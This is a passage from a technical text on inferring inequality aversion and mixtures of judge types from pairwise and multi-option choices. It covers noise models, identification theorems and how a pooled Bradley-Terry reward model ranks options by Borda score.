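| 0.6 | 16.7 | 70% | 91% | 12% |

The last pair separates the first two judges better than the second pair does, because its cut-off, about 0.87, lies between their values of p. To tell the two judges apart with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need roughly 300 answers on the second pair (70% against 77%) but only about 100 on the last (55% against 41%). Since no judge will answer the same question 100 times, it is better to spread the questions over many pairs with different cut-offs and estimate p and τ together.

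This calculation assumes that the noise is logistic and has the same scale for every pair. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines what we can still infer if we assume only that the noise is symmetric. A preference for one option then implies that the judge picks it at least half the time, but the share could be anything from 50% to 100%, and it could differ between two ways of asking. The shares in the table would show only which side of each cut-off the judge is on. For any symmetric noise, a judge who picks (9, 1) 70% of the time and (36, 4) 41% of the time must have a p between ½ and 0.87.

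Judges may also answer inconsistently because their priorities conflict, not only because they are careless. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a judge with several priorities that can conflict, such as saving the most people and protecting their own family. If the judge must choose, they may resolve the conflict differently each time, and the analyst will record the inconsistency as noise. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

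Some egalitarian priorities apply to a whole series of decisions and cannot be detected from single comparisons. For example, a judge might want two districts to receive equal totals over the year. Choosing (9, 1) this month and (1, 9) next month gives each district 10, while choosing (4, 4) twice gives each only 8. This judge can care greatly about equality and still reject every equal split. The instructions should therefore state whether each decision stands alone.

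### Where the noise enters

Economists often add the noise to utility instead of log M. If the judge's rule is a sum of curved payoffs, the score of an allocation is the sum over recipients of

x^(1−e) / (1 − e), or log x when e = 1

where e = 1 − p is Atkinson's inequality-aversion parameter. Without noise, this rule ranks allocations exactly as the power mean does. With noise, the two versions can make very different predictions. The table shows how often a judge picks (4, 4) over (9, 2).

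| Inequality aversion e | Noise on the sum of utilities, scale 1 | Noise on log M, scale 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 27% |
| 1 | 47% | 43% |
| 2 | 53% | 73% |
| 3 | 52% | 86% |
| 5 | 50% | 93% |

A judge with e above about 1.2 prefers (4, 4), but in the middle column its share peaks at 53% near e = 2 and then falls back towards 50%. Strong inequality aversion therefore looks like indifference, although we would expect a more egalitarian judge to choose (4, 4) more reliably. This happens because the utilities of all payoffs above 1 shrink towards zero as e rises. The difference between the options shrinks too, from 0.11 at e = 2 to 0.014 at e = 5, while the noise stays the same.

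In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) prove that this happens with every pair of gambles where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. The result covers both standard families of curves, the power curves above and exponential curves. They also advise caution when using such models for trade-offs between one's own payoff and another person's, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiments.

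This makes e hard to estimate, because two values, one on each side of the peak, can produce the same share of choices. Also, when the scale is fixed at 1, no value of e fits a judge who picks (4, 4) 90% of the time. The closest is about 2, however egalitarian the judge is. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes the problem worse, because a judge with e = 2 then picks the equal split only 50.3% of the time.

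Estimating the scale together with e helps, but the scale then has to vary enormously from person to person. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed 253 Danish adults' choices between gambles. They compared a model that adds noise to utility with one in which the risk-aversion parameter varies from choice to choice.

| | Risk aversion, noise on utility | Risk aversion, random parameter | Precision, noise on utility | Precision, random parameter |
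|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.47 | 1.87 | 129 | 2.7 |

With the precision held at its value for the whole sample, the estimate for the most risk-averse fifth fell to 0.71 under the first model but was 1.92 under the second. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, used data from the same experiment to estimate each person's risk aversion separately, and found that assuming the same amount of noise for everyone compressed the estimates into a narrow range. A developer who fits a separate p to each judge but gives all judges the same noise on utility could therefore conclude that the judges agree much more than they do.

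### Two ways to repair the noise model

One remedy is to measure the strength of a preference in a unit that doesn't shrink as e rises. The power mean M does this because it is the amount per person that, if shared equally, the judge would consider as good as the allocation. Pardeshi and colleagues' noise on log M avoids the problem whenever one option is an equal split, because raising e then lowers only the unequal option's value.

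It can still fail when neither option is an equal split. Take (7, 7, 4) and (10, 4, 4), which have the same total and the same minimum. With a scale of 5, a judge with p = 0 picks (7, 7, 4) 58% of the time. The share rises to 66% at p = −3, but returns to 58% at p = −10 and approaches 50% as p falls towards minus infinity, because a maximin judge is indifferent between them. Keffert and Schweizer argue that in such cases the problem is the pair, not the noise model, since a weakening preference should produce less consistent choices.

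One proposal is to score each option by the payment that would make it as good as the best one available. For allocations, the payment could be an equal amount added to everybody's payoff. A judge with e = 2 would need an extra 0.53 for each person to accept (9, 2) in place of (4, 4), and a maximin judge would need an extra 2. These amounts are in the same unit as the payoffs, so the noise can be read in that unit too.

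The other remedy, which Apesteguia and Ballester recommend, is to make p random. For each answer, the judge draws a value of p from a distribution centred on their usual one and applies it without error. On a pair with a single cut-off, the judge picks the equal split if the drawn value falls below the cut-off, so the chance of picking it always rises as their usual p falls.

The analyst still needs at least two pairs to separate the usual p from its spread. If p varies logistically and the judge picks (9, 1) over (4, 4) 70% of the time, the usual p could be 0.75 with a spread of 0.30, or 1 with a spread of 0.59. The judge would pick (4, 1) over (2, 2) 93% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second. With noise on log M, the same two values of p gave 77% and 70%, so answers to several pairs can also help the analyst tell which noise model is right.

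People occasionally choose an allocation that gives everybody less, which random p alone cannot explain. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a small probability that the judge gives the opposite of the intended answer. They estimate it at about 5% for the Danish sample. If a judge levels down (chooses a more equal allocation that gives everybody less) much more often than they make mistakes on other obvious questions, the power mean is probably the wrong family of welfare rules.

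One drawback of using the spread of p is that a spread of 1 makes a judge with p = ½ very erratic but hardly affects one with p = −10, where changes in p matter little. Letting log(1 − p) vary instead makes the spread of p proportional to e and keeps p below 1.

### A formula or a neural network?

All these methods assume that the judge follows a power mean. A developer could instead train a neural network to score the payoffs, using the same loss as any other reward model. The network can represent many rules that no single p fits, such as securing 10 for each person and then maximising the total. It can also represent a judge whose inequality aversion depends on the stakes. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies welfare rules like this, where someone might prefer (9, 1) to (4, 4) but (400, 400) to (900, 100). A power mean can't represent these preferences, because multiplying every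 payoff by 100 doesn't change its ranking.

This flexibility requires more data than one judge is likely to provide. Fifty answers are enough to estimate p and τ roughly, but a network with thousands of parameters can fit the same answers, mistakes included, in many different ways. The log d bound doesn't apply to the network, because that bound relies on the power means allowing few sets of answers. The network also has little basis for scoring a small payoff against a large one if the judge compares small payoffs only with small ones and large payoffs only with large ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives a bound on errors in the recovered score differences that gets weaker as the compared options become less well connected.

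The biggest difference appears on payoffs outside the range of the training data. Suppose a judge has p = ½, so the value of each payoff is its square root, and all the training payoffs are at most 20. A curve that follows the square root up to 20 and is flat above that fits the judge's answers equally well. Yet the true rule gives (90, 10) and (40, 40) the same score, while the flat curve gives (40, 40) 8.9 and (90, 10) only 7.6. A network could learn either curve or some other one.

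Research on choices between gambles suggests that this risk is real. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared standard economic formulas with flexible machine-learning models. The flexible models generally predicted better within a domain, but the formulas did better when trained on some domains and tested on others. According to a later review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), the formulas had the advantage specifically when the training and test data involved different gambles, and it is not yet clear how widely this holds. The formulas also had decades of research behind them. By contrast, a power mean fitted to a judge who penalises gaps would extrapolate in the wrong direction with high confidence.

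A formula is much easier to interpret than a network. From an estimate of p = ½, a policy maker can see that (9, 1) is as good as 4 each, and a margin of error shows how certain that is. With a network, the developer has to search for the equal split with the same score as (9, 1), then repeat the search for other allocations because the implied p may vary.

As a compromise, Chen and Liu fit a utility curve of any shape that never falls, never gets steeper and has a limited slope. They estimate the noise scale at the same time, in a form that avoids spurious local minima. They apply the method to gambles, but the same mathematics covers a welfare rule that averages a curve over recipients with equal weights. In tests with a simulated investor, adding these restrictions worked better than using the choices alone. The curve's accuracy still depends on which pairs the analyst asks about. The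 restrictions also don't settle how to extrapolate the curve, since both the square root and its flattened version can satisfy them.

With one judge, the power mean is a sensible starting point, and more flexible models can be used to check it. The developer can set aside some pairs, including some with payoffs larger than any in the training data, and compare the models' predictions on them. If a flexible model does clearly better on pairs within the training range, the judge probably follows a different formula, and the pairs where the power mean fails should show what it is missing. For example, failures only at high stakes suggest that inequality aversion changes with the stakes, while frequent levelling down suggests a dislike of gaps.

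## When judges follow different rules

Many preference datasets contain only one or two answers from each judge, and some don't record who gave which answer. An analyst with such data can't fit a rule to each person but can still calculate the share of judges who chose each option. If the judges follow different rules, we can ask whether these shares reveal the mixture, meaning which rules people follow and how many follow each.

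Suppose each judge has their own coefficients from the linear family, θ = (a, b, −c), for the sum, the minimum and the spread. For a pair of options A and B, let x list how much higher A is than B on each of these three features. A judge picks A with probability σ(θ·x), where σ is the logistic function and θ·x multiplies each difference by its coefficient and adds up the results. The share of judges who pick A is the average over the population:

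share choosing A = ∫ σ(θ·x) f(θ) dθ

Here f(θ) describes how common each set of coefficients is. Economists call this model the random-coefficients logit. For example, suppose judges choose between (9, 1) and (4, 4). The first has a sum 2 higher and a minimum 3 lower. A judge with θ = (1, 0, 0) picks (9, 1) 88% of the time, and one with θ = (0, 1, 0) picks it 5% of the time. If half the judges are of each kind, together they pick it 46% of the time. The model assumes that the pairs a judge sees don't depend on the judge's rule, which the analyst can ensure by assigning pairs at random.

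### Opposite rules cancel out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that pairs can't always reveal f, even with infinitely many judges. Suppose half the judges have coefficients θ and the other half have −θ. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the share choosing A is

½ σ(θ·x) + ½ σ(−θ·x) = ½ σ(θ·x) + ½ (1 − σ(θ·x)) = ½

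This holds for every pair and every θ. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like long responses and half like short ones. The longer response then wins 50% of the time, whether the two groups feel strongly about length or hardly care. A population with no opinion about length would also give 50%.

The same argument works for any population. Write σ(t) as ½ + h(t), where h(−t) = −h(t). If we take each θ together with its opposite, the share becomes

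share choosing A = ½ + ∫ h(θ·x) [f(θ) − f(−θ)] dθ

where the integral includes only one member of each opposite pair. The shares therefore depend on f only through f(θ) − f(−θ), the amount by which judges with one rule outnumber judges with the opposite rule. A population in which 60% like long responses and 40% like short ones to the same degree gives the same shares as one in which 20% like long responses and 80% don't care.

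### When nobody holds the opposite rule

This problem is less serious for allocations than for chatbot responses, because some rules have opposites that almost nobody follows. For example, the opposite of the sum rule is to make the total as small as possible. If a rule and its opposite never both occur, we can recover f from the difference f(θ) − f(−θ). Where the difference is positive, it equals f(θ), and everywhere else f(θ) is zero.

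This holds if every judge welcomes an equal gain for everyone. With three recipients, adding 1 to each payoff raises the sum by 3 and the minimum by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the assumption is that 3a + b is positive for every judge. All the θs then lie on the same side of a plane through the origin. This region, called a half-space, never contains both θ and −θ. The assumption allows for judges who level down, such as someone who prefers (4, 4) to (9, 5) but would still welcome the same gain for everybody.

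Econometricians proved that this kind of assumption works for threshold models, in which a judge picks A whenever θ·x plus a noise term is positive. Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, treat the noise as one more coefficient that varies between people. They show that choices identify the distribution if one coefficient has a known sign and the options vary enough, but not in general. The published version (1998) assumes only that the coefficients lie in some half-space. Gautier and Kitamura (2011), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, turn this result into a formula for estimating f that, as above, keeps only the positive part of the difference. Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric Classes for Identification in Random Coefficients Models*, note that the half-space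 isn't needed as long as no rule occurs together with its exact opposite.

These theorems allow the noise to have any distribution, so they cover the Bradley-Terry model, which is a threshold model with logistic noise. However, they recover each judge's coefficients and noise only relative to each other, because doubling them all changes no choices. If the noise is logistic and unrelated to the judge's rule, it should also be possible to work out how common decisive and hesitant judges are, because the noise distribution is then known. This is an inference from the theorems, not part of them.

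Because the coefficients have no fixed unit, the correlations between them are not identified. Ichimura and Thompson prove this and warn that published estimates of the correlations should be interpreted cautiously. Judges who care more about the minimum may or may not appear to care more about the spread, depending on how we scale each judge's coefficients. For allocations, a natural solution is to divide each judge's coefficients by 3a + b. The third coefficient is then the amount each recipient would have to gain for the judge to accept one more unit of spread. For a judge with a = 1, b = 0 and c = ½, that amount is about 0.17.

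The theorems also require a wide range of questions. Differences in the sum, minimum and spread can occur in every combination with three recipients, but not with two. If judges made no mistakes, small payoffs would be enough, because multiplying all the differences by ten wouldn't change any choice. If they do make mistakes, the proofs require differences of every size, however large. Gaillac and Gautier show that a limited range can be enough if f is sufficiently smooth, but an experiment with 20 fixed pairs falls well short of what any of these results assume.

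Even with ideal questions, estimation is difficult. Gautier and Kitamura explain that very different distributions can produce nearly the same shares, so a small sampling error in the shares can cause a large error in f. Their estimator limits this error by smoothing the result, which also blurs fine detail. An analyst might learn that judges fall into an efficiency-minded group and an egalitarian group, but not whether the egalitarian group is really two groups.

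The half-space assumption can be tested. If it holds, the positive values of f(θ) − f(−θ) add up to 1. In the example where 60% like long responses and 40% like short ones, they add up to 0.2, because the other 80% of the population cancels out. A more direct test is to ask judges to choose between (5, 5, 5) and (25, 25, 25). Nearly everyone should pick the second, and the share should approach 100% as the gain increases.

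Chatbot responses have no obvious counterpart to an equal gain for everyone, since some people like formality, detail or humour and others dislike them. Economists often use price for this purpose, because nearly everybody prefers to pay less. A developer could similarly offer annotators a small bonus for choosing one of the two responses. The bonuses would have to vary a lot, and some annotators might choose the response with the bonus regardless of which one they prefer.

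### Judges who differ only in p

Identification is much easier if judges differ in only one respect. Suppose every judge follows a power mean with equal weights and makes no mistakes, but p varies from person to person. A judge picks (9, 1) over (4, 4) exactly when their p is above ½, so the share choosing (9, 1) is the share with p above ½. A ladder of pairs with different cut-offs then traces the distribution of p, even if each judge answers only one question. The invented example below uses the ladder from earlier.

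| Pair | Share choosing the unequal allocation | What the share adds |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (2, 2) | 10% | 10% have p above 1 |
| (9, 1) or (4, 4) | 30% | 20% have p between ½ and 1 |
| (4, 1) or (2, 2) | 55% | 25% have p between 0 and ½ |
| (6, 2) or (3, 3) | 75% | 20% have p between −1 and 0, and 25% have p below −1 |

This works because, as p rises, the preferred allocation changes only once, from the equal one to the unequal one, a property called single crossing. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Methods for Binary Response Models with Random Coefficients*, compare this kind of model to a demand curve, where the share of people who buy something at a given price is the share who value it at that price or more. They also point out that the answers determine only how many people lie between neighbouring thresholds, not where between them each person lies.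 In the example, the 25% with p below −1 could all follow maximin or all have p = −1.5.

Single crossing also makes it possible to distinguish two populations that look identical on one pair. Suppose that in one population half the judges follow the sum rule and half follow maximin, while in the other everyone has p = ½ and tosses a coin when indifferent. Both populations choose (9, 1) over (4, 4) half the time, but their choice rates differ on other pairs.

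| Pair | Half sum rule, half maximin | Everyone has p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) or (4, 4) | 50% choose (9, 1) | 50% choose (9, 1) |
| (4, 1) or (2, 2) | 50% choose (4, 1) | 100% choose (4, 1) |
| (16, 1) or (7, 7) | 50% choose (16, 1) | 0% choose (16, 1) |

In the divided population, the share stays at 50% on every pair where the unequal allocation has the larger total and the smaller minimum. In the united population, it jumps from 0% to 100% as the pair's cut-off passes ½.

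Mistakes reduce this contrast. If judges with p = ½ have logistic noise on log M with a scale of 5, the 100% falls to 64% and the 0% rises to 36%. When mistakes are equally likely on every pair, the analyst can estimate the error rate from pairs with an obvious answer and use it to recover the true shares. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong, a true share of 10% appears as 18% and a true share of 75% appears as 70%.

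But one kind of noise can't be removed in this way. In the random-p model that Apesteguia and Ballester recommend, a judge draws a new value of p for each answer. If all judges draw from the same distribution, they produce exactly the same shares as a population in which each judge has a fixed p and these values follow that distribution. So with one answer per judge, we can't tell whether people disagree with one another or each person is inconsistent. The data show how p varies across answers, but we need other evidence to learn how it varies across people.

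The ladder also fails if the judges differ in more than p. A share that falls where it should rise would be some evidence of this, for example if more judges chose (3, 1) over (2, 2) than chose (9, 1) over (4, 4). Pairs with more than one cut-off, such as (11, 5, 5) and (10, 7, 4), don't belong on the ladder, because the share choosing (11, 5, 5) would combine the most egalitarian judges with the least egalitarian ones.

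### Asking about three options

Suppose the users who disagree about length are choosing among short, medium and long responses. Those who like length give the three responses scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the others give them scores of 2, 0 and −2. Users still split 50–50 on every pair, but when they choose from all three, only 12% pick the medium response and 44% pick each of the others. Users who didn't care about length would pick each response a third of the time. If the scores were −1, 0 and 1 for one group and the reverse for the other, 24% would pick the medium response, so its share also indicates how strongly the two groups disagree.

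Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove a general result of this kind. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, one choice from each of infinitely many judges identifies f under four conditions:

- The judge chooses from at least three options.
- The options' features vary freely, at least within a small range around zero.
- The options a judge sees are unrelated to the judge's coefficients.
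- Extreme coefficients are rare enough that the distribution's moments don't grow too quickly, which is true of normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

The theorem doesn't need a half-space or unlimited payoffs. But it requires the noise to be logistic, while the threshold theorems allow noise of any shape.

Two of the experiments described earlier included a suitable choice. Engelmann and Strobel, and later Fehr, Naef and Schmidt, asked participants to choose among (14, 4, 5), (11, 4, 6) and (8, 4, 7). The minimum is always 4, and the second option is halfway between the others in both sum and spread. If all participants had the same linear coefficients and logistic noise, nearly a third would choose the second option, given how the rest divided between the first and the third. Only 7% chose it in Berlin, and 15% to 20% did in the four groups in Munich and Zurich. This pattern would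 make sense if some participants wanted a larger total and others wanted more equality.

This doesn't prove that there are two groups, though. The logit treats the noise on each option as independent, but people may react in similar ways to similar options, which would also reduce the middle option's share. So would a single type of judge who prioritizes the total on some days and equality on others. The choices do show that one fixed linear rule with independent logistic noise describes these participants poorly.

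Chidambaram and colleagues tested the benefit of a third option with simulated users of three personality types. Two types, each 30% of the users, had exactly opposite coefficients, and the remaining 40% had unrelated ones. Each user chose once from two or three phrases. The researchers then used EM-DPO, an algorithm that looks for hidden types and trains a language model for each. For each type, they measured how often the best of these models predicted that type's preferences.

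| Training data | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Unrelated type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Large dataset with the true types labelled | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option helped with the opposed types, but the results were still far below those with labelled types. Part of the gain may have come from the extra information in a choice among three phrases rather than two. The theorem guarantees recovery with unlimited data, but this test suggests that recovery may be far from complete with a realistic amount.

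### Mixtures that three options don't reveal

The theorem of Fox and colleagues applies when a few features describe every option and the analyst can vary them. Often the options are a fixed list of responses, and each type of judge can give each response any score. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives an example with four options in which comparing pairs or triples is not enough to identify the mix of judges.

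| | Half the judges rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Population 2 | b, a, c, d | a, b, d, c |

In both populations, half the judges prefer a to b, half prefer c to d, and everyone prefers both a and b to either c or d. The distribution of rankings over any three options is also the same in both. For example, half the judges in each population rank a first, b second and c third, and the other half rank b first, a second and c third.

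Suppose, for example, that a and b are ways to divide money, and c and d are ways to divide hours of care. In each case, the first option has the larger total and the second is more equal. Population 1 then consists of people who favour the total in both cases and people who favour equality in both cases. In population 2, those who favour the total for money favour equality for care, and those who favour equality for money favour the total for care. A developer who wanted to know whether people apply the same principle to money and care could not find out by asking about two or three of these options at a time. Oh and Shah cite a more general result that, in larger examples of this kind, questions with more options also fail to distinguish the populations.

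These judges never make mistakes, but mistakes can help the analyst identify the types. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, reports a theorem by Chierichetti and colleagues about two equally common types who choose with logistic noise. If there are at least three options, choices from pairs and triples identify both types' scores. The noise helps because judges occasionally choose an option they usually rank low, and how often they do so depends on the rest of their ranking. But if judges are nearly always consistent, such choices are so rare that the analyst would need an enormous dataset to use them.

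Identification can fail again if the two types are not equally common. Tang shows that with three options, different pairs of types can then produce the same choices in every pair and in the triple, even if the analyst knows how common each type is. A mixture chosen at random would almost never be one of these cases. Tang conjectures, but does not prove, that they do not occur with four options.

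### What a second answer adds

Oh and Shah's two populations are easy to distinguish if each judge compares a with b and then c with d. In population 1, everyone who picks a also picks c, whereas in population 2 they pick d. The shares for each question are the same as before, so all the new information comes from knowing which two answers each judge gave.

Repeating a question can separate disagreement from inconsistency. Suppose judges choose between (9, 1) and (4, 4), and later between (90, 10) and (40, 40), which is the same question to anyone who follows a power mean. In each of the following populations, half the answers favour the unequal allocation:

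- If everyone is undecided and answers at random, 50% of judges make the same choice twice.
- If half the judges pick the unequal allocation 90% of the time and the others pick it 10% of the time, 82% make the same choice twice.
- If half always pick it and the others never do, everyone makes the same choice twice.

More generally, let π be the probability that a particular judge picks the unequal allocation. The share of judges who pick it both times is the average of π². Subtracting the square of the overall share gives the variance of π across judges, which measures how much they disagree. In the second population this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, so π has a standard deviation of 0.4. The calculation assumes that a judge's two answers are independent given π. Judges who remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent would make the population look more divided than it is.

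A few answers to different questions can also indicate which type a judge belongs to. Suppose there are two equally common types, and on each of four pairs one type picks the unequal allocation 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time. After one unequal choice, the probability that the judge is of the first type is 80%. After three unequal choices and one equal choice, it is

0.8³ × 0.2 / (0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8) = 94%

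The analyst doesn't know the types in advance, but can estimate them from answers that tend to occur together. Oh and Shah's method multiplies answers from the same judge, two and three at a time, and averages the products over all judges. It uses these averages to estimate how each type answers every pair, then fits a separate set of scores for each type. Oh and Shah prove that the number of judges needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of options, provided that the types' answers differ enough and the comparisons link all the options together.

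With enough answers from each judge, we don't need to assume anything about the mixture, because we can estimate each judge's coefficients directly. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this requires at least as many suitably different pairs as there are coefficients. For the linear family with three recipients, three pairs are enough if we know how often the judge makes each choice:

| Pair | Difference between the options | Judge picks the first | Result |
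|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, 4) or (10, 4, 4) | Spread is 6 lower | 65% | 6c = 0.62, so c = 0.10 |
| (11, 5, 5) or (10, 7, 4) | Minimum is 1 higher | 60% | b = 0.41 |
| (6, 6, 6) or (5, 5, 5) | Sum is 3 higher, minimum is 1 higher | 90% | 3a + b = 2.20, so a = 0.60 |

Nobody will answer each question often enough to reveal these percentages, so the analyst would spread the questions over many pairs. There are still only a few coefficients to estimate. A reward model for text, by contrast, may use thousands of features, and Chidambaram and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect enough answers from each annotator to estimate all their coefficients. Finding a few types that many annotators share requires far fewer answers from each person.

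### The types that researchers have found

Economists have used repeated choices to look for such types among real people. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) asked 174 Swiss university students to make a series of choices between two allocations of money for themselves and another person. In some choices, the other person had previously treated the student kindly or unkindly. The researchers fitted a finite mixture model, which estimates each type's preferences, how common the type is, and the probability that each student belongs to it. They set the number of types but not each type's preferences. The table shows how much each type would pay to change the other person's payoff by $1 when neither kindness nor unkindness played a part.

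| Type | Share of students | When ahead of the other person | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents to add $1 | 19 cents to add $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents to add $1 | 7 cents to add $1 |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | No significant amount | 78 cents to take away $1 |

An average can hide large differences between the groups. Weighted by these shares, the average student who is behind would pay only about 3 cents to add $1 to the other person's payoff, although nine students in ten belong to types that would pay at least 7 cents. The average is so low because the smallest group, the behindness-averse tenth, has strong preferences in the opposite direction. Bruhin and colleagues also estimated a single set of preferences for everybody, but they warn that it would be seriously misleading because it treats the behindness-averse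 students' choices as random mistakes.

They chose three types because, with three, the model assigned nearly every student to one type with a probability close to 1, and both the assignments and the types' preferences were stable over time. With two or four types, the assignments were less clear and the estimated preferences changed substantially between measurements.

The three types also predicted how students behaved in other games, including ten trust games, in which the student decided whether to reward another player's trust at various costs. The model needed only 12 preference parameters for the 160 students in this test. A model with separate preferences for each student needed 640 and predicted only slightly better. The model with three types predicted that behindness-averse students would never reward trust, since they place no positive value on anybody else's payoff, but they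 did so when the cost was moderate.

None of the three types above is inequality averse in the usual sense of disliking both having less than others and having more, but other studies have found people who are. In *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) found an inequality-averse type, an altruistic type and a predominantly selfish type in a broad sample of the Swiss population. Their clustering method didn't require them to describe the types in advance, and a person's type was related to their support for redistribution. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller in which about two-thirds of 3,500 people in a German internet panel were inequality averse.

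Differences between students and other people could explain much of this conflict. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, compared the two groups with the same methods and found all three types in the general population but only the altruistic and selfish types among students. This agrees with the earlier finding that economics students were less likely than other people to choose the most equal allocation. A developer who recruits annotators mainly from universities could miss an entire type, which no statistical method could then recover from the sample.

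The statistical model also affects which preferences a study finds. Bellemare and colleagues found a lot of inequality aversion, but Bruhin and colleagues object that the model in that study ruled out altruism and pure selfishness from the start. Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type among their own students, and showed with simulations that their method would have detected one. Yet Epper and colleagues did find selfish students. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because someone who would pay only 7 to 15 cents to give another person $1 behaves selfishly unless helping is very cheap, and could be called either moderately altruistic or predominantly selfish.

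It is also unclear whether people fall into distinct types. The estimates of p for American adults in the previous budget experiments varied widely, and a few types may be a convenient summary of a continuous range. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge this about their method but defend types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and to estimate from limited data. If so, the best number of types may depend on how many answers each person gives, since more answers reveal finer differences.

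These types describe people with a stake in the outcome, so a developer can't assume they apply to spectators. A spectator is never ahead or behind, and the students who would pay to reduce a richer person's payoff might divide money between two strangers quite generously. Selfish people could follow any rule when their own money isn't involved. To find out which types exist among spectators, the developer would have to ask each one several questions about other people's payoffs and fit the mixture to those answers.

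## What one Bradley-Terry model makes of everyone's answers

Developers usually fit one model to everyone's answers and seldom look for different types of judge. The model ranks the options by Borda score, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited answers, a free score for every option and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. Write P(a, c) for the share of judges who pick a over c, and r for the fitted scores. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for each option a:

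sum over c ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c ≠ a of P(a, c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for option a if a meets every other option once, and the right side is the number a actually gets on average. Dividing the right side by the number of other options gives a's Borda score. The model therefore matches each option's average win rate exactly, even though its predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong.

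Suppose r(a) is higher than r(b). Under the model, a is then more likely than b to beat any third option, and more likely than not to beat b. This makes the left side larger for a than for b, so the right side must be larger too, and a has the higher Borda score. If r(a) and r(b) are equal, the same reasoning gives equal Borda scores, so the two rankings always agree.

Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They also allow some options to appear more often than others, in which case comparisons against the more frequent options count for more. The proof assumes that the developer draws the two options in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to other methods of choosing pairs.

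If all judges share the same scores and make logistic mistakes, the model can match every pair, and the true scores solve the equations whichever options the developer includes. When judges disagree, the developer's choice of options can change the ranking.

### Two options that nobody wants

Suppose 60% of judges follow the sum rule, 40% follow maximin, and nobody makes mistakes. The developer first compares (9, 1), (7, 2) and (4, 4), then adds (3, 3) and (2.5, 2.5), which are worse for everyone than (4, 4).

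| Option | Sum | Minimum | Borda score among the first three | Borda score among all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (7, 2) | 9 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | – | 0.45 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 2.5 | – | 0.20 |

With three options, the pooled model looks efficiency-minded. With five, it looks equality-minded, although no judge has changed their mind about anything.

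This happens because the two groups of judges rank the new options differently. Sum-rule judges put both at the bottom, so (9, 1) stays two places above (4, 4). Maximin judges put both between (4, 4) and (9, 1), so (4, 4) is now four places above (9, 1) instead of two. Borda scores add up places, so the maximin judges' preference for (4, 4) now counts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, against 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the sum-rule judges' preference for (9, 1).

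Adding only (3, 3) would produce a tie between (9, 1) and (4, 4). Drawing (3, 3) twice as often as the other options would break the tie in favour of (4, 4). Adding (8.9, 0.9), a slightly worse version of (9, 1), to the five options puts (9, 1) back in first place, by 0.68 to 0.64.

With three options, the fitted score of (9, 1) is 0.54 higher than that of (4, 4), and the model predicts that 63% of judges prefer (9, 1), close to the true 60%. With five options, (4, 4) scores 0.37 higher, and the model predicts that 59% prefer it, but only 40% do. If a developer then trains a language model on these scores, with β = 5 in the earlier formula, the odds between the two allocations shift by a factor of 15 towards (9, 1) with the three-option scores and by a factor of 6 towards (4, 4) with the five-option scores.

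Developers usually sample their options from a language model. If the model writes many mediocre egalitarian plans and few mediocre efficient ones, the best egalitarian plan gains an advantage unrelated to the judges' views on equality.

### What a single fitted p means

An analyst might fit one power mean to the same pooled answers, with noise on log M and equal weights. The estimate of p is about 1.3 for the three options (though p = 1 fits almost as well) and about 0.3 for all five. The judges' actual values are 1 and minus infinity. More answers would narrow each estimate's margin of error but would not bring the two estimates closer together.

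No value of p gives the Borda ranking of the five options. That ranking puts (4, 4) above (9, 1), which requires p below ½, and (9, 1) above (7, 2), which requires p above about 0.59. A mixed group can produce a ranking that no person with a consistent rule of this kind would give.

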